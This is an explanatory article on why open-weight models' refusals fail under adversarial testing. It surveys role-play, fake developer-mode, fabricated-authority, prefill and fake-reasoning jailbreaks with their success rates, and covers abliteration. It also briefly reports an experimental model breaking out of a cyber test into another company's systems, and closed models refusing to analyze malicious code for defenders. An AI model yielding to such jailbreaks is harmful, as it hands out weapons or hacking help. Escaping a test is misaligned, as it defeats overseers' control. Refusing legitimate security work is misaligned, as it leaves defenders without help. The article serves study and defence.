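# Jailbreaks that transfer unchanged across model generations and why open-weight safeguards fail under adversarial testing

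## How open-weight models are trained to refuse

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China release models this way, as does Meta in the United States. Closed models stay on their developers' servers, and customers pay to use them. Open-weight models are now widely used. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026.

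Most open-weight models refuse when someone asks for help with a chemical weapon or with breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a technique that makes a model give such help anyway. Some jailbreaks are blocks of text pasted in front of a request, and some of those have worked on one release of a model and then, unchanged, on the next. A refusal is text the model writes, so knowing how a model writes helps explain how this can happen.

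### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, short chunks that are often a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model starts again with the slightly longer text. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the step as

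$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *M* is the model, *x* is the request, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* of the answer, and *y<sub>&lt;t</sub>* is everything in the answer before that position. Multiply these probabilities together and you have the probability of the whole answer.

The model refuses when the tokens that begin a refusal are much more probable than the tokens that begin an answer. No step in this loop allows good requests and blocks bad ones. Every token already in the text changes the odds for the next one, no matter who put it there.

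The first long stage of training, pretraining, runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. DeepSeek pretrained the smaller of its two V4 models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it has not yet learned to hold a conversation. Given a question, it may write five more, as if continuing an exam paper.

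A chat also reaches the model as a single document. Software joins the messages into one text, using special tokens to mark where each message begins and which role it belongs to. There are usually three roles: system, user and assistant. The system message comes first and sets the model's role and rules, and the operator of the service normally writes it. The assistant's messages are the model's own. In an example from Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, the system message asks for a chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software joins the two messages and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

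The roles are a convention that the model learns in training. According to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, language models work on a linear sequence of tokens and have no built-in handling of roles. Developers also steer their own models through text in that sequence. For V4's most thorough reasoning mode, DeepSeek starts the system message with an extra instruction to take no shortcuts. Before giving a final answer, V4 works through the problem in a reasoning trace, which is set off by its own pair of markers. The model processes the developer's rules, the user's request, the trace and the partial answer as one sequence of tokens.

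### Teaching a model to decline

Refusal training comes after pretraining and teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It uses broadly the same methods that teach a model to be polite or to write working code.

It commonly starts with examples. People, or another model, write conversations in which a harmful request meets a refusal, and training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of that refusal more probable after that request. In symbols, it lowers

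$$-\sum_t \log P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is now the harmful request and the *y*'s are the tokens of the model refusal. The sum is large when the refusal is improbable and falls towards zero as the refusal becomes near certain.

Nobody can write an example for every harmful request, so the next stage uses answers that the model itself produces. In preference training, a person or a model compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the grader gives high scores for refusing harmful requests and low scores for helping with them, training pushes the model to refuse harmful requests well beyond those in the original examples.

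DeepSeek-V4 is a current open-weight model that combines these stages. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. Where no simple test could check an answer, the model being trained also graded answers against written rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model by distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each token. Any tendency to refuse in the released model must also have come through this distillation step.

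A grader also has to mark down needless refusals, or the model will learn that declining is always safe. Needless refusals can hinder legitimate work, as in a case Hall describes from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

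What refusal training changes is the probability of answers. As Struppek and colleagues describe it, such training often teaches a model to give high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful prompt. High is not the same as certain, and the gap matters when asking again costs nothing. Take a model that complies with a given harmful request one time in a hundred. Someone who asks 115 times has a chance of

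$$1 - 0.99^{115} \approx 0.69$$

of getting at least one harmful answer. The number 115 comes from an actual test. Struppek and colleagues put each of 179 harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to several open-weight models 115 times with no trick at all. The 0528 update of DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next held up best under the same treatment. Refusal is a matter of degree, and the degree varies a lot between models.

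Refusal training by itself does not remove knowledge. If a model learned dangerous chemistry in pretraining, refusal training makes it less likely to write that chemistry down, but no step in the training finds the chemistry in the weights and deletes it. Abliteration, which means editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, would otherwise be of little use, because the edit teaches the model nothing new.

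Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, limiting what the model learned about hacking before releasing its weights in November 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises while keeping general coding skills. The idea is that nobody can talk a model into explaining what it never learned. It is less clear how well this works for hacking, since much of the skill involved is coding skill.

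### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Refusal training is one of several safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI models by attacking them, also lists input and output filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. For open-weight models, the important difference between these safeguards is where each one is located.

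Refusal training is stored in the model's weights, so it is included when someone downloads them. The other safeguards are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that run alongside the main model. An input filter checks the request and can block it before it reaches the main model. An output filter checks the answer and can block it before it reaches the user. A reasoning monitor checks the main model's reasoning trace for signs that it is heading towards something dangerous, before any answer appears.

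These layers help because they can fail in different ways. Suppose a jailbreak uses a long story to make the main model treat a dangerous request as harmless. The answer still has to pass an output filter, and if that filter reads only the answer, the story has no effect on it. The attacker then has to fool the model and also disguise its answer. A developer can also replace a filter without retraining the model. Hall says more broadly that companies with closed models can change their safeguards as new risks emerge.

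But anyone who runs an open-weight model locally can leave out the filters, so Struppek and colleagues conclude that such models must rely mainly on safeguards trained into the weights. The developer also cannot recall the weights once they are public.

### Who controls what

The same model can be easy or hard to attack depending on how a person accesses it. The system message, the opening of the answer, and the filters matter most.

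| Where the model runs | System message | Opening of the answer | Filters and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| A hosted programming interface | Usually the caller | The caller, if the host allows it | Host |
| A copy on the user's machine | User | User | User, who need not have any |

In a developer's own app, users control little beyond the text of their messages. The developer writes the system message, runs any filters it has chosen on its own servers, and has the model start its answer without prefilled text.

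A hosted programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send messages to a model on someone else's servers. The customer usually also writes the system message. The sample code in Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API's Partial Mode* includes a system message instructing the model to reject questions involving terrorism, racism or explicit content. That is a sensible default, but the customer can delete it because it is in their own code.

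Some hosts also accept a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer that the model continues as if it had written it. Prefills have ordinary uses. Moonshot AI offers them to developers who want a customer-service bot to open every reply with the same greeting, or who need to finish an answer cut off by a length limit. The example in DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* starts the model's reply inside a block of Python code, so that the user gets only the program. DeepSeek also lets the caller supply the reasoning text that comes before the answer. Huawei Cloud, which hosts other companies' models, supports prefills too and uses a DeepSeek model in its example.

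Not every host offers prefilling. Anthropic used to recommend it for fixing the format of an answer or keeping a character consistent in role-play, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. Its models from Claude 4.6 onward no longer accept a prefilled answer, according to the software company Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The host of an API decides whether to allow prefilling and also controls the filters. But an open-weight model may have many hosts, so a caller who dislikes one company's rules can try another's.

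A user who runs the model on their own machine has no host, so they can write the system message or leave it empty. They can prefill either the answer or the reasoning trace with one setting in the widely used software library that Hugging Face documents. They can also change the weights or download a copy that someone else has changed. For example, Struppek and colleagues used a publicly available abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 when they needed a model that would write attack text without refusing.

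### A cake recipe, refused

The remaining terms are easier to learn from a harmless example, in which a developer trains a model to refuse all requests for cake recipes even though its pretraining text contained many of them.

Suppose a model is trained to refuse requests for cake recipes. A direct request asks for a recipe plainly, without trying to get around the safeguards. A tester writes 200 direct requests, each for a different cake, and the model refuses them all. The tester then wraps each request in a story about a baker teaching an apprentice, and 190 of the answers contain a usable recipe. The story is a jailbreak with an attack success rate (ASR) of 95%, compared with zero for the direct requests. It is also a universal jailbreak, a term FAR.AI uses only for a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

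A year later the developer releases a new version of the model. The tester pastes in the old story unchanged and gets 160 recipes out of 200. An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was made for.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how judges decide whether an answer is usable. A recipe that lists flour, eggs and sugar but gives no quantities might pass with one judge and fail with another. For real harmful requests, Struppek and colleagues used two AI models as judges. In their main results, an answer counted as a success only if both models rated its helpfulness at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. That threshold was strict, but the attempt rule was generous, since the attacker got five versions of each attack and needed only one to work. ASRs are hard to compare without knowing the judge and the number of attempts behind each one.

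The cake model scored zero on direct requests and 95% under a jailbreak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found similar results for real threats in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, which refused every direct request but complied with at least 98% of them under attack.

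## Stress tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI published an adversarial stress test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 11 May 2026 and one of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 November. In both, testers actively tried to defeat the model's safeguards. The models come from different companies, but their results were similar. Both gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests, but almost always gave harmful answers when the requests were placed inside the best jailbreaks.

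### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The requests in the May test concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities. Struppek and colleagues sent them through DeepSeek's official API, so they did not need the hardware to run the model. V4-Pro refused every request they made directly.

They then tried three jailbreaks. One simulated a developer's test mode with no restrictions. Another invented a user with special authorization. The third was a prefill that made it look as if the model had already assessed the request as safe and begun to help.

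| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public "developer test mode" jailbreak | 100% | About 15 minutes | User's message |
| Fabricated privileged identity | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | User's message and system message |
| Prefilled mock safety assessment | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | User's message, system message and opening of the answer |

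These rates cover all domains together. No attack fell below 98% in any single domain, so all three easily meet FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak.

The attack that required the least time and access also had the highest success rate. Someone had made it for V4-Pro's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and the FAR.AI team reused it unchanged. Public material also helped in FAR.AI's later tests of closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks came from forums and code repositories that a person could find in about 15 minutes.

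Anyone who can type to the model can try an attack that needs only the user's message. It might also work in DeepSeek's own app, but FAR.AI tested only the API. In the app, DeepSeek writes the system message and may run different filters. The other two attacks need the extra control that an API customer has.

The tests used DeepSeek's API, so they also tested any filters DeepSeek runs there. If there were any, they stopped almost nothing. A downloaded copy need not have filters, so these attacks should work at least as well on it.

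FAR.AI tested whether jailbreaking made V4-Pro less capable, since a weakened model might comply with harmful requests but give useless answers. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks, and the testers describe its answers to the harmful requests as highly detailed.

### What the DeepSeek figures leave open

In their short write-up of the May test, Struppek and colleagues do not give the number of requests, identify the judge or publish the scores behind the finding about ability. They do not report that any specialist checked whether the harmful answers were correct. FAR.AI documents some of its other work much more fully. In its February study of prefills, for example, it identifies the set of requests and both judges and gives the threshold for success.

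If every request counted once and equally, the test used at least 223 requests. A rate of 99.6% means that at least one request failed, and one failure in fewer than 223 requests would round to a lower percentage.

That is enough to make the success rates believable, but it leaves some doubt about the perfect refusal rate. Suppose the testers put 223 direct requests to the model and got no harmful answers. The highest true rate of compliance, *p*, that would still produce such a clean result one time in twenty is given by

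$$(1-p)^{223} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.013$$

A model that complied 1.3% of the time could therefore have passed. If every attempt had that chance of success, someone who asked 115 times, as in the February study, would have about a 79% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. V4-Pro may well comply less often, but the May results don't show whether it does, because the testers do not say how often they repeated each request.

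The missing judge matters more, because a lenient judge might count a vague or partial answer as harmful help and a strict one would not. Refusals are easy to recognize, though, so no plausible judge could create the whole gap between 0% and 98% or more. In the February study, Struppek and colleagues required two AI judges to agree and hid the prefilled text from both, so that an incriminating opening written by the attacker could not count against the model.

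Even a strict AI judge's score may not show whether a procedure for making a dangerous substance would work. V4-Pro kept its ability, which suggests that the jailbreaks did not make it worse at chemistry, but a model that does well on ordinary chemistry tasks may still give incorrect instructions for a weapon. Someone with the right expertise would have to check the answers. The jailbreaks appear to have removed the refusals almost completely, but how much real help the answers gave is less certain.

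The choice of requests also affects the result. The cloud company Ubicloud tested V4-Pro with two public sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and gave it 84.42 out of 100 for refusing. Three other models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, scored about 98. StrongREJECT covers disinformation, hate and non-violent crime as well as violence, so V4-Pro may refuse reliably on weapons but less reliably on milder harms. Each benchmark also came with its own judge, and Ubicloud ran only a subset of the requests, which could account for part of the difference.

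The disagreement is larger on jailbreaks. Ubicloud gave V4-Pro 93.5 for resisting PAIR and GCG, two well-known automated attacks, but in FAR.AI's test a jailbreak prompt from social media worked every time. A good score against two attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist others.

### Did DeepSeek leave a known weakness unpatched?

FAR.AI found that a jailbreak made for V3.2 also worked on V4-Pro. In their summary, Struppek and colleagues go further, concluding that the known vulnerability "remains completely unpatched". Later they write, more carefully, that updates to the model's internal safeguards, "if any", failed to address it.

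The test shows that V4-Pro was still vulnerable to the jailbreak in May, but not what DeepSeek had done about it. The result would be the same if DeepSeek had never heard of the jailbreak or if it had trained V4-Pro to resist it and failed. A success rate alone therefore cannot explain why old jailbreaks survive a new release.

There is also no figure for how often the jailbreak worked on V3.2. The jailbreak's success rate on V4-Pro was 100%, so V4-Pro is at least as vulnerable to it as V3.2 was, but without a figure for V3.2 it is impossible to tell whether V4-Pro is more vulnerable.

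Struppek and colleagues also warn that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model after release, so a shared jailbreak can keep working on them indefinitely. That is true of downloaded copies, but this test ran on DeepSeek's own servers, where the company can add a filter or replace the model at any time. Even a crude filter that recognized this one text would have stopped the unmodified attack on the API, although an attacker could then try rewording it.

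The FAR.AI post includes no comment from DeepSeek, and the testers do not say whether they contacted the company before publishing. They say they generally tell developers about weaknesses that can be patched and share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The November test covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests. The testers then wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using the same short text for every request. With this prefill, Kimi gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests, and the attack worked in every domain they tested.

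The 99.4% figure is reported as "up to", so it is the highest in a range, while the 99.6% and 100% for V4-Pro combine all the domains. These numbers therefore can't be used to rank the two models. Both models show a similar-sized drop from direct requests to requests under attack.

An earlier Kimi model had shown a similar drop. In the February study by Struppek and colleagues, Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the best models at refusing direct requests, yet the most effective type of prefill got harmful answers to more than 90% of them. The difference between 90% and 99.4% does not show that Kimi became weaker, because the attacks were different. In February a helper model wrote new openings for each request, and the attacker got five versions of each. In November one fixed text was enough, which makes the attack much easier to pass on because a person could copy it once and use it for any request.

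Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The weights were out by the time FAR.AI published its results, and anyone running them can prefill an answer without a host's permission.

FAR.AI's results came out two weeks after Moonshot's removal of cyber-related data from training, so the removal was not a response to them. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that the company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim concerns the cyber knowledge in the model, while FAR.AI tested whether the model would output it.

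The removal appears to have had a modest effect, based on Moonshot's own figures. On an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts Moonshot described concern hacking, so there is no reason to expect them to limit what a jailbroken Kimi can explain about chemistry or biology.

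### Hacking tasks that Kimi did not refuse

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and AISI did not need a jailbreak. The 0.3% figure therefore does not show that the model almost never helps with hacking unless someone jailbreaks it. AISI used three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. On one range, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

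Kimi K3's safeguards had a similar gap. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that they allowed K3 to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, in agentic work, where the model carries out many steps by itself. The gap mattered less then because K3 was weaker at hacking. In results published by the US standards agency NIST, K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

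These results are consistent with FAR.AI's. A request for help with a cyberattack states a harmful purpose, and Kimi has learned to refuse it. But security professionals break into test networks as part of their job, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. A criminal can take advantage of this by describing a real company's network as a test. An attacker would usually have needed the prefill to get help with the chemical and biological requests in FAR.AI's test, but describing the job as ordinary security work may be enough for some hacking.

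## How role-play and fake authority get past refusal training

The test-mode and authorization jailbreaks that Struppek and colleagues used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on false claims alone. The best-known explanation for why such claims work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates all of today's models. It proposed that refusal training has two weaknesses, called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

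### Two weaknesses in refusal training

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict by creating a context in which a refusal would break an instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text.

Wei and colleagues trace the competition to the training itself. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, whose training aimed to maximize roughly

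$$R - \beta D + \gamma L$$

where *R* is the grader's score for an answer, *D* is how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and *L* is how well it still predicts pretraining text. The numbers β and γ set how much the last two terms count. Refusing a harmful request can raise *R*, but so can following instructions. Training therefore weighs refusal against other goals and never makes it a fixed rule.

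Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 harmful requests with added rules that banned the usual wording of a refusal. The model gave harmful answers to 25% of 32 requests, compared with 3% when nothing was added. It gave none when they reversed the rules, which suggests that the effect depended on the content of the rules and not just on the presence of extra text.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can understand a kind of request it never learned to refuse, because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than refusal training does. Wei and colleagues showed this with Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests in Base64, apparently because its refusal training did not extend to the code it had learned to read. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it could not read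 the code.

The gap can also appear with ordinary language. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, refuse less when a question about a dangerous subject must be answered with a single letter.

Wei and colleagues could not look inside the closed models they tested, so they had only indirect evidence for either cause. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are poorly understood. They are also hard to separate, because a long role-play prompt both gives instructions and looks unlike a typical refusal example.

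Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. Broader training seems to have stopped these attacks, but with a drawback, because Claude also refused a harmless request placed inside the same role-play. Other kinds of attack still worked, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in their pool got a harmful answer.

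### A character, a test mode and a special permission

The cake model from earlier, which refuses all requests for cake recipes, can show how both weaknesses help an attacker.

Suppose a model has been trained to refuse requests for cake recipes. A user asks it to play a pastry chef who never turns a student away, then asks the chef for a sponge cake recipe. Playing a character is normally harmless, so instruction training has rewarded the model for doing it well. Because the chef would answer, refusing would break the user's instruction. Refusal training has less effect than usual because most of its examples were plain requests for cake, and few involved role-play. Once the model has written a sentence or two in the chef's voice, a recipe is the natural continuation.

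The user could instead claim that the model is in a test mode with the recipe ban switched off. This claim is about the rules, so the model does not have to pretend to be anyone. Models learn to change how they work in response to some text, such as the system-message instruction that makes V4 reason more thoroughly. A false notice can look much like a real one, and refusal training may include few examples where someone says the ban is off and the model should still refuse.

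A user can also claim to be a licensed chemist with permission to see the information. This tactic is hard to train away because such claims are often true and sometimes ought to matter. Developers want a model to help real chemists, and training against needless refusals teaches it to give people the benefit of the doubt. The model may recognize that a request is sensitive and still answer it, because the answer would be appropriate if the claim were true.

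An attacker can also combine these claims. If the odds of the cake model complying are 1 to 100 and each claim multiplies the odds by ten, the chance of getting a recipe is about 1% with no claim, 9% with one, 50% with two and 91% with three. Real claims won't multiply this neatly, but Wei and colleagues found that combinations were much stronger than their parts. Three simple attacks that worked on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests to GPT-4 worked on 56% when combined, and a version with more elements worked on 94%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this to mismatched generalization, in which a model may resist each attack alone, but the combination can be too unlike its refusal training for the model to refuse.

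### From "Do Anything Now" to current models

Ordinary users found these tricks before researchers had explained them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The earliest large family of prompts, which gave the paper its name, appeared in January 2023 and told ChatGPT to play a character who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. By February people were sharing longer prompts that claimed ChatGPT was in a developer mode, and later ones claimed that the conversation was exempt from the usual ethical rules.

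Wei and colleagues took several of the most popular prompts from a sharing site in April 2023 and tried them on three models. Their results show how much the effect depended on the model:

| Share of 32 harmful requests answered | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play character | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| "Developer mode" | 78% | 53% | 0% |

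Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and found an average success rate of 68.5% on GPT-3.5. The best prompt reached 99.8%. These averages cannot be compared with success rates on weapons requests, because the questions also covered subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, which models often answered without a jailbreak.

After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. But when they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI's changes seem to have depended heavily on the exact wording.

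Persuasion can get past refusal training without an invented character or mode. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including appeals to emotion and endorsements by an authority, and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using them. Within ten trials, the rewritten requests succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only the highest harm score counted as success, which is strict, but allowing ten trials is generous. If the trials were independent, a method that worked only about 22% of the time on each trial would reach about 92% over ten. More recently, *PsychJail* (2026) describes an attacker model that learns from the target's replies which tactic to use next.

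Old persona and test-mode prompts still worked on some newer models in 2025. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 attack methods on five small open-weight models. The median success rate ranged from 2% to 26%, depending on the model. But a "developer mode" prompt that Wei and colleagues had tested in 2023 was the most effective method on Llama-3.1-8B, at 40%. A popular role-play character prompt from the same 2023 tests succeeded more than 90% of the time on Ministral 8B.

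Other recent measurements suggest that the effect of a persona varies. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) found that persona prompts lowered refusal rates on several models and made other attacks stronger, but an automated search had selected those prompts because they worked. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) measured how 15 role prompts shared by users changed a jailbreak's success rate, which was 14% without a role. The changes ranged from a drop of 10 percentage points to a rise of 50. In another test, telling Llama-2-7B to be conscientious made no difference to one attack and raised the success rate of another by 56 percentage points. It is therefore hard to predict from the character alone whether a role will weaken a model.

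Authority has a more consistent effect, at least on harmless questions. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested this by suggesting wrong answers to trivia questions and changing only the description of the source. Every open-weight model tested changed the fewest answers when the source was described as uncertain and the most when it was described as verified. The experiment separates the effect of claimed authority from the effect of adding text, though the results for trivia may not carry over to requests about weapons.

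### Why a model cannot check who is speaking

A language model on its own cannot verify who is writing to it, because it has only the text and an impostor can type anything a real official could. A chemical supplier, by contrast, can ask for a license and phone the office that issued it. To check identity, whoever runs the model has to provide something outside the text, such as an account system.

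The markers around each message record its role but not which person wrote it, so they do not solve this problem. Models also do not follow the markers reliably. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify a speaker largely by style.

Ye and colleagues found that text that sounded like a model's reasoning registered internally as its reasoning, even when it was labeled as the user's. They placed identical passages of ordinary web text inside different role markers and trained small classifiers to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The reasoning registered as reasoning at an average of 85% with the correct markers,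 and still at 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's.

Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning to harmful requests, all within the user's message, and tested this attack on six OpenAI models. These models complied with at most 4% of direct requests and standard jailbreaks. The new attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of them, including the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and between 17% and 52% of the time on the other three, which were GPT-5 models.

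Absurd reasons for complying worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. When Ye and colleagues kept the argument but removed the style of the model's own reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. These attacks imitated the model itself, while the test-mode and authorization jailbreaks imitated a developer or an official, so the same figures may not apply to them. The weakness is similar, though, because in each case text gains influence by sounding as if it came from a trusted source.

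### Ranking instructions by source

Developers have tried to fix part of this by training models to give some sources priority over others. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that a model should rank the system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above text from web pages and other tools. They assume the system message comes from the application's developer. If it sets up a car-sales bot, for example, a user may ask the bot to speak Spanish but may not turn it into a gardening helper.

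They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking with two kinds of example. In the first, instructions from different levels agreed. For instance, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into separate instructions, placed these at different levels, and trained the model to respond as it would to the original request. In the second, a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one, or to refuse if that was impossible.

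The training improved resistance to the main attacks by up to 63%, and to attacks left out of the training, including jailbreaks, by up to 34%. But Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreak text in the system message, where following the ranking would have meant obeying it, so the ranking cannot explain why the model refused more often. The model may have become more likely to refuse any text that looks like an attack. That would fit another of their results, in which it refused harmless requests more often when they resembled jailbreaks.

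A ranking also resolves only conflicts between instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) counts a jailbreak as a failure of ranking when it makes a model violate a higher-priority instruction. If the system message is empty, the user's false claim doesn't conflict with any higher-priority instruction.

The ranking helps an attacker who can write the system message. When Wei and colleagues put a prompt describing an evil character in the user's message, GPT-4 refused all 32 requests. After they moved the character to the system message, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of them. The fabricated identity in the DeepSeek test also relied on control of the system message.

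Making models better at ranking instructions by source could make fake authority more effective. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested models on conflicts between the system message and the user. User text in the style of a jailbreak almost always overrode the system message on two Llama models, but had no comparable effect on gpt-oss-20b or two Gemma 4 models. However, authoritative wording in the system message made gpt-oss-20b follow it 27 percentage points more often, while barely affecting Llama-3.1-8B, which had been less resistant to the user text. These conflicts did not involve harmful requests, so the test does not show directly that gpt-oss-20b is easier to jailbreak with fake authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that training on ranking gives text more influence once it carries a privileged label, which makes correct labeling important.

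Models are also far from reliable at ranking instructions by source. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), six models fully carried out the system message's task in only 9.7% to 55% of direct conflicts before extra training. Some of those failures were mistakes in doing the right task. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates such mistakes from cases where a reasoning model overlooks an instruction or misidentifies its source. A forged system message can work without any of these errors, because the model can read the label correctly, apply the ranking correctly and still obey the attacker.

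### The refusal direction

Open weights let researchers see what changes inside a model when it refuses. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation, which each layer updates. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of this space that controls refusal. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

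$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x)$$

*H* is a set of harmful requests, *N* is a set of harmless ones, and *a(x)* is the activation for request *x* at one layer and token position. They used 128 requests of each kind, calculated *r* at many layers and positions, and kept the version that best controlled refusal.

If activations had only two numbers, the harmful average might be (4, 1) and the harmless average (1, 1). Then *r* is (3, 0), and the refusal direction points along the first number. To remove it from an activation *x*, they calculated

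$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one. An activation of (3.5, 2) becomes (0, 2). The second number, which might represent the subject of the request, stays the same.

Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of removing and adding the refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and abliteration makes such a removal permanent in the weights. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

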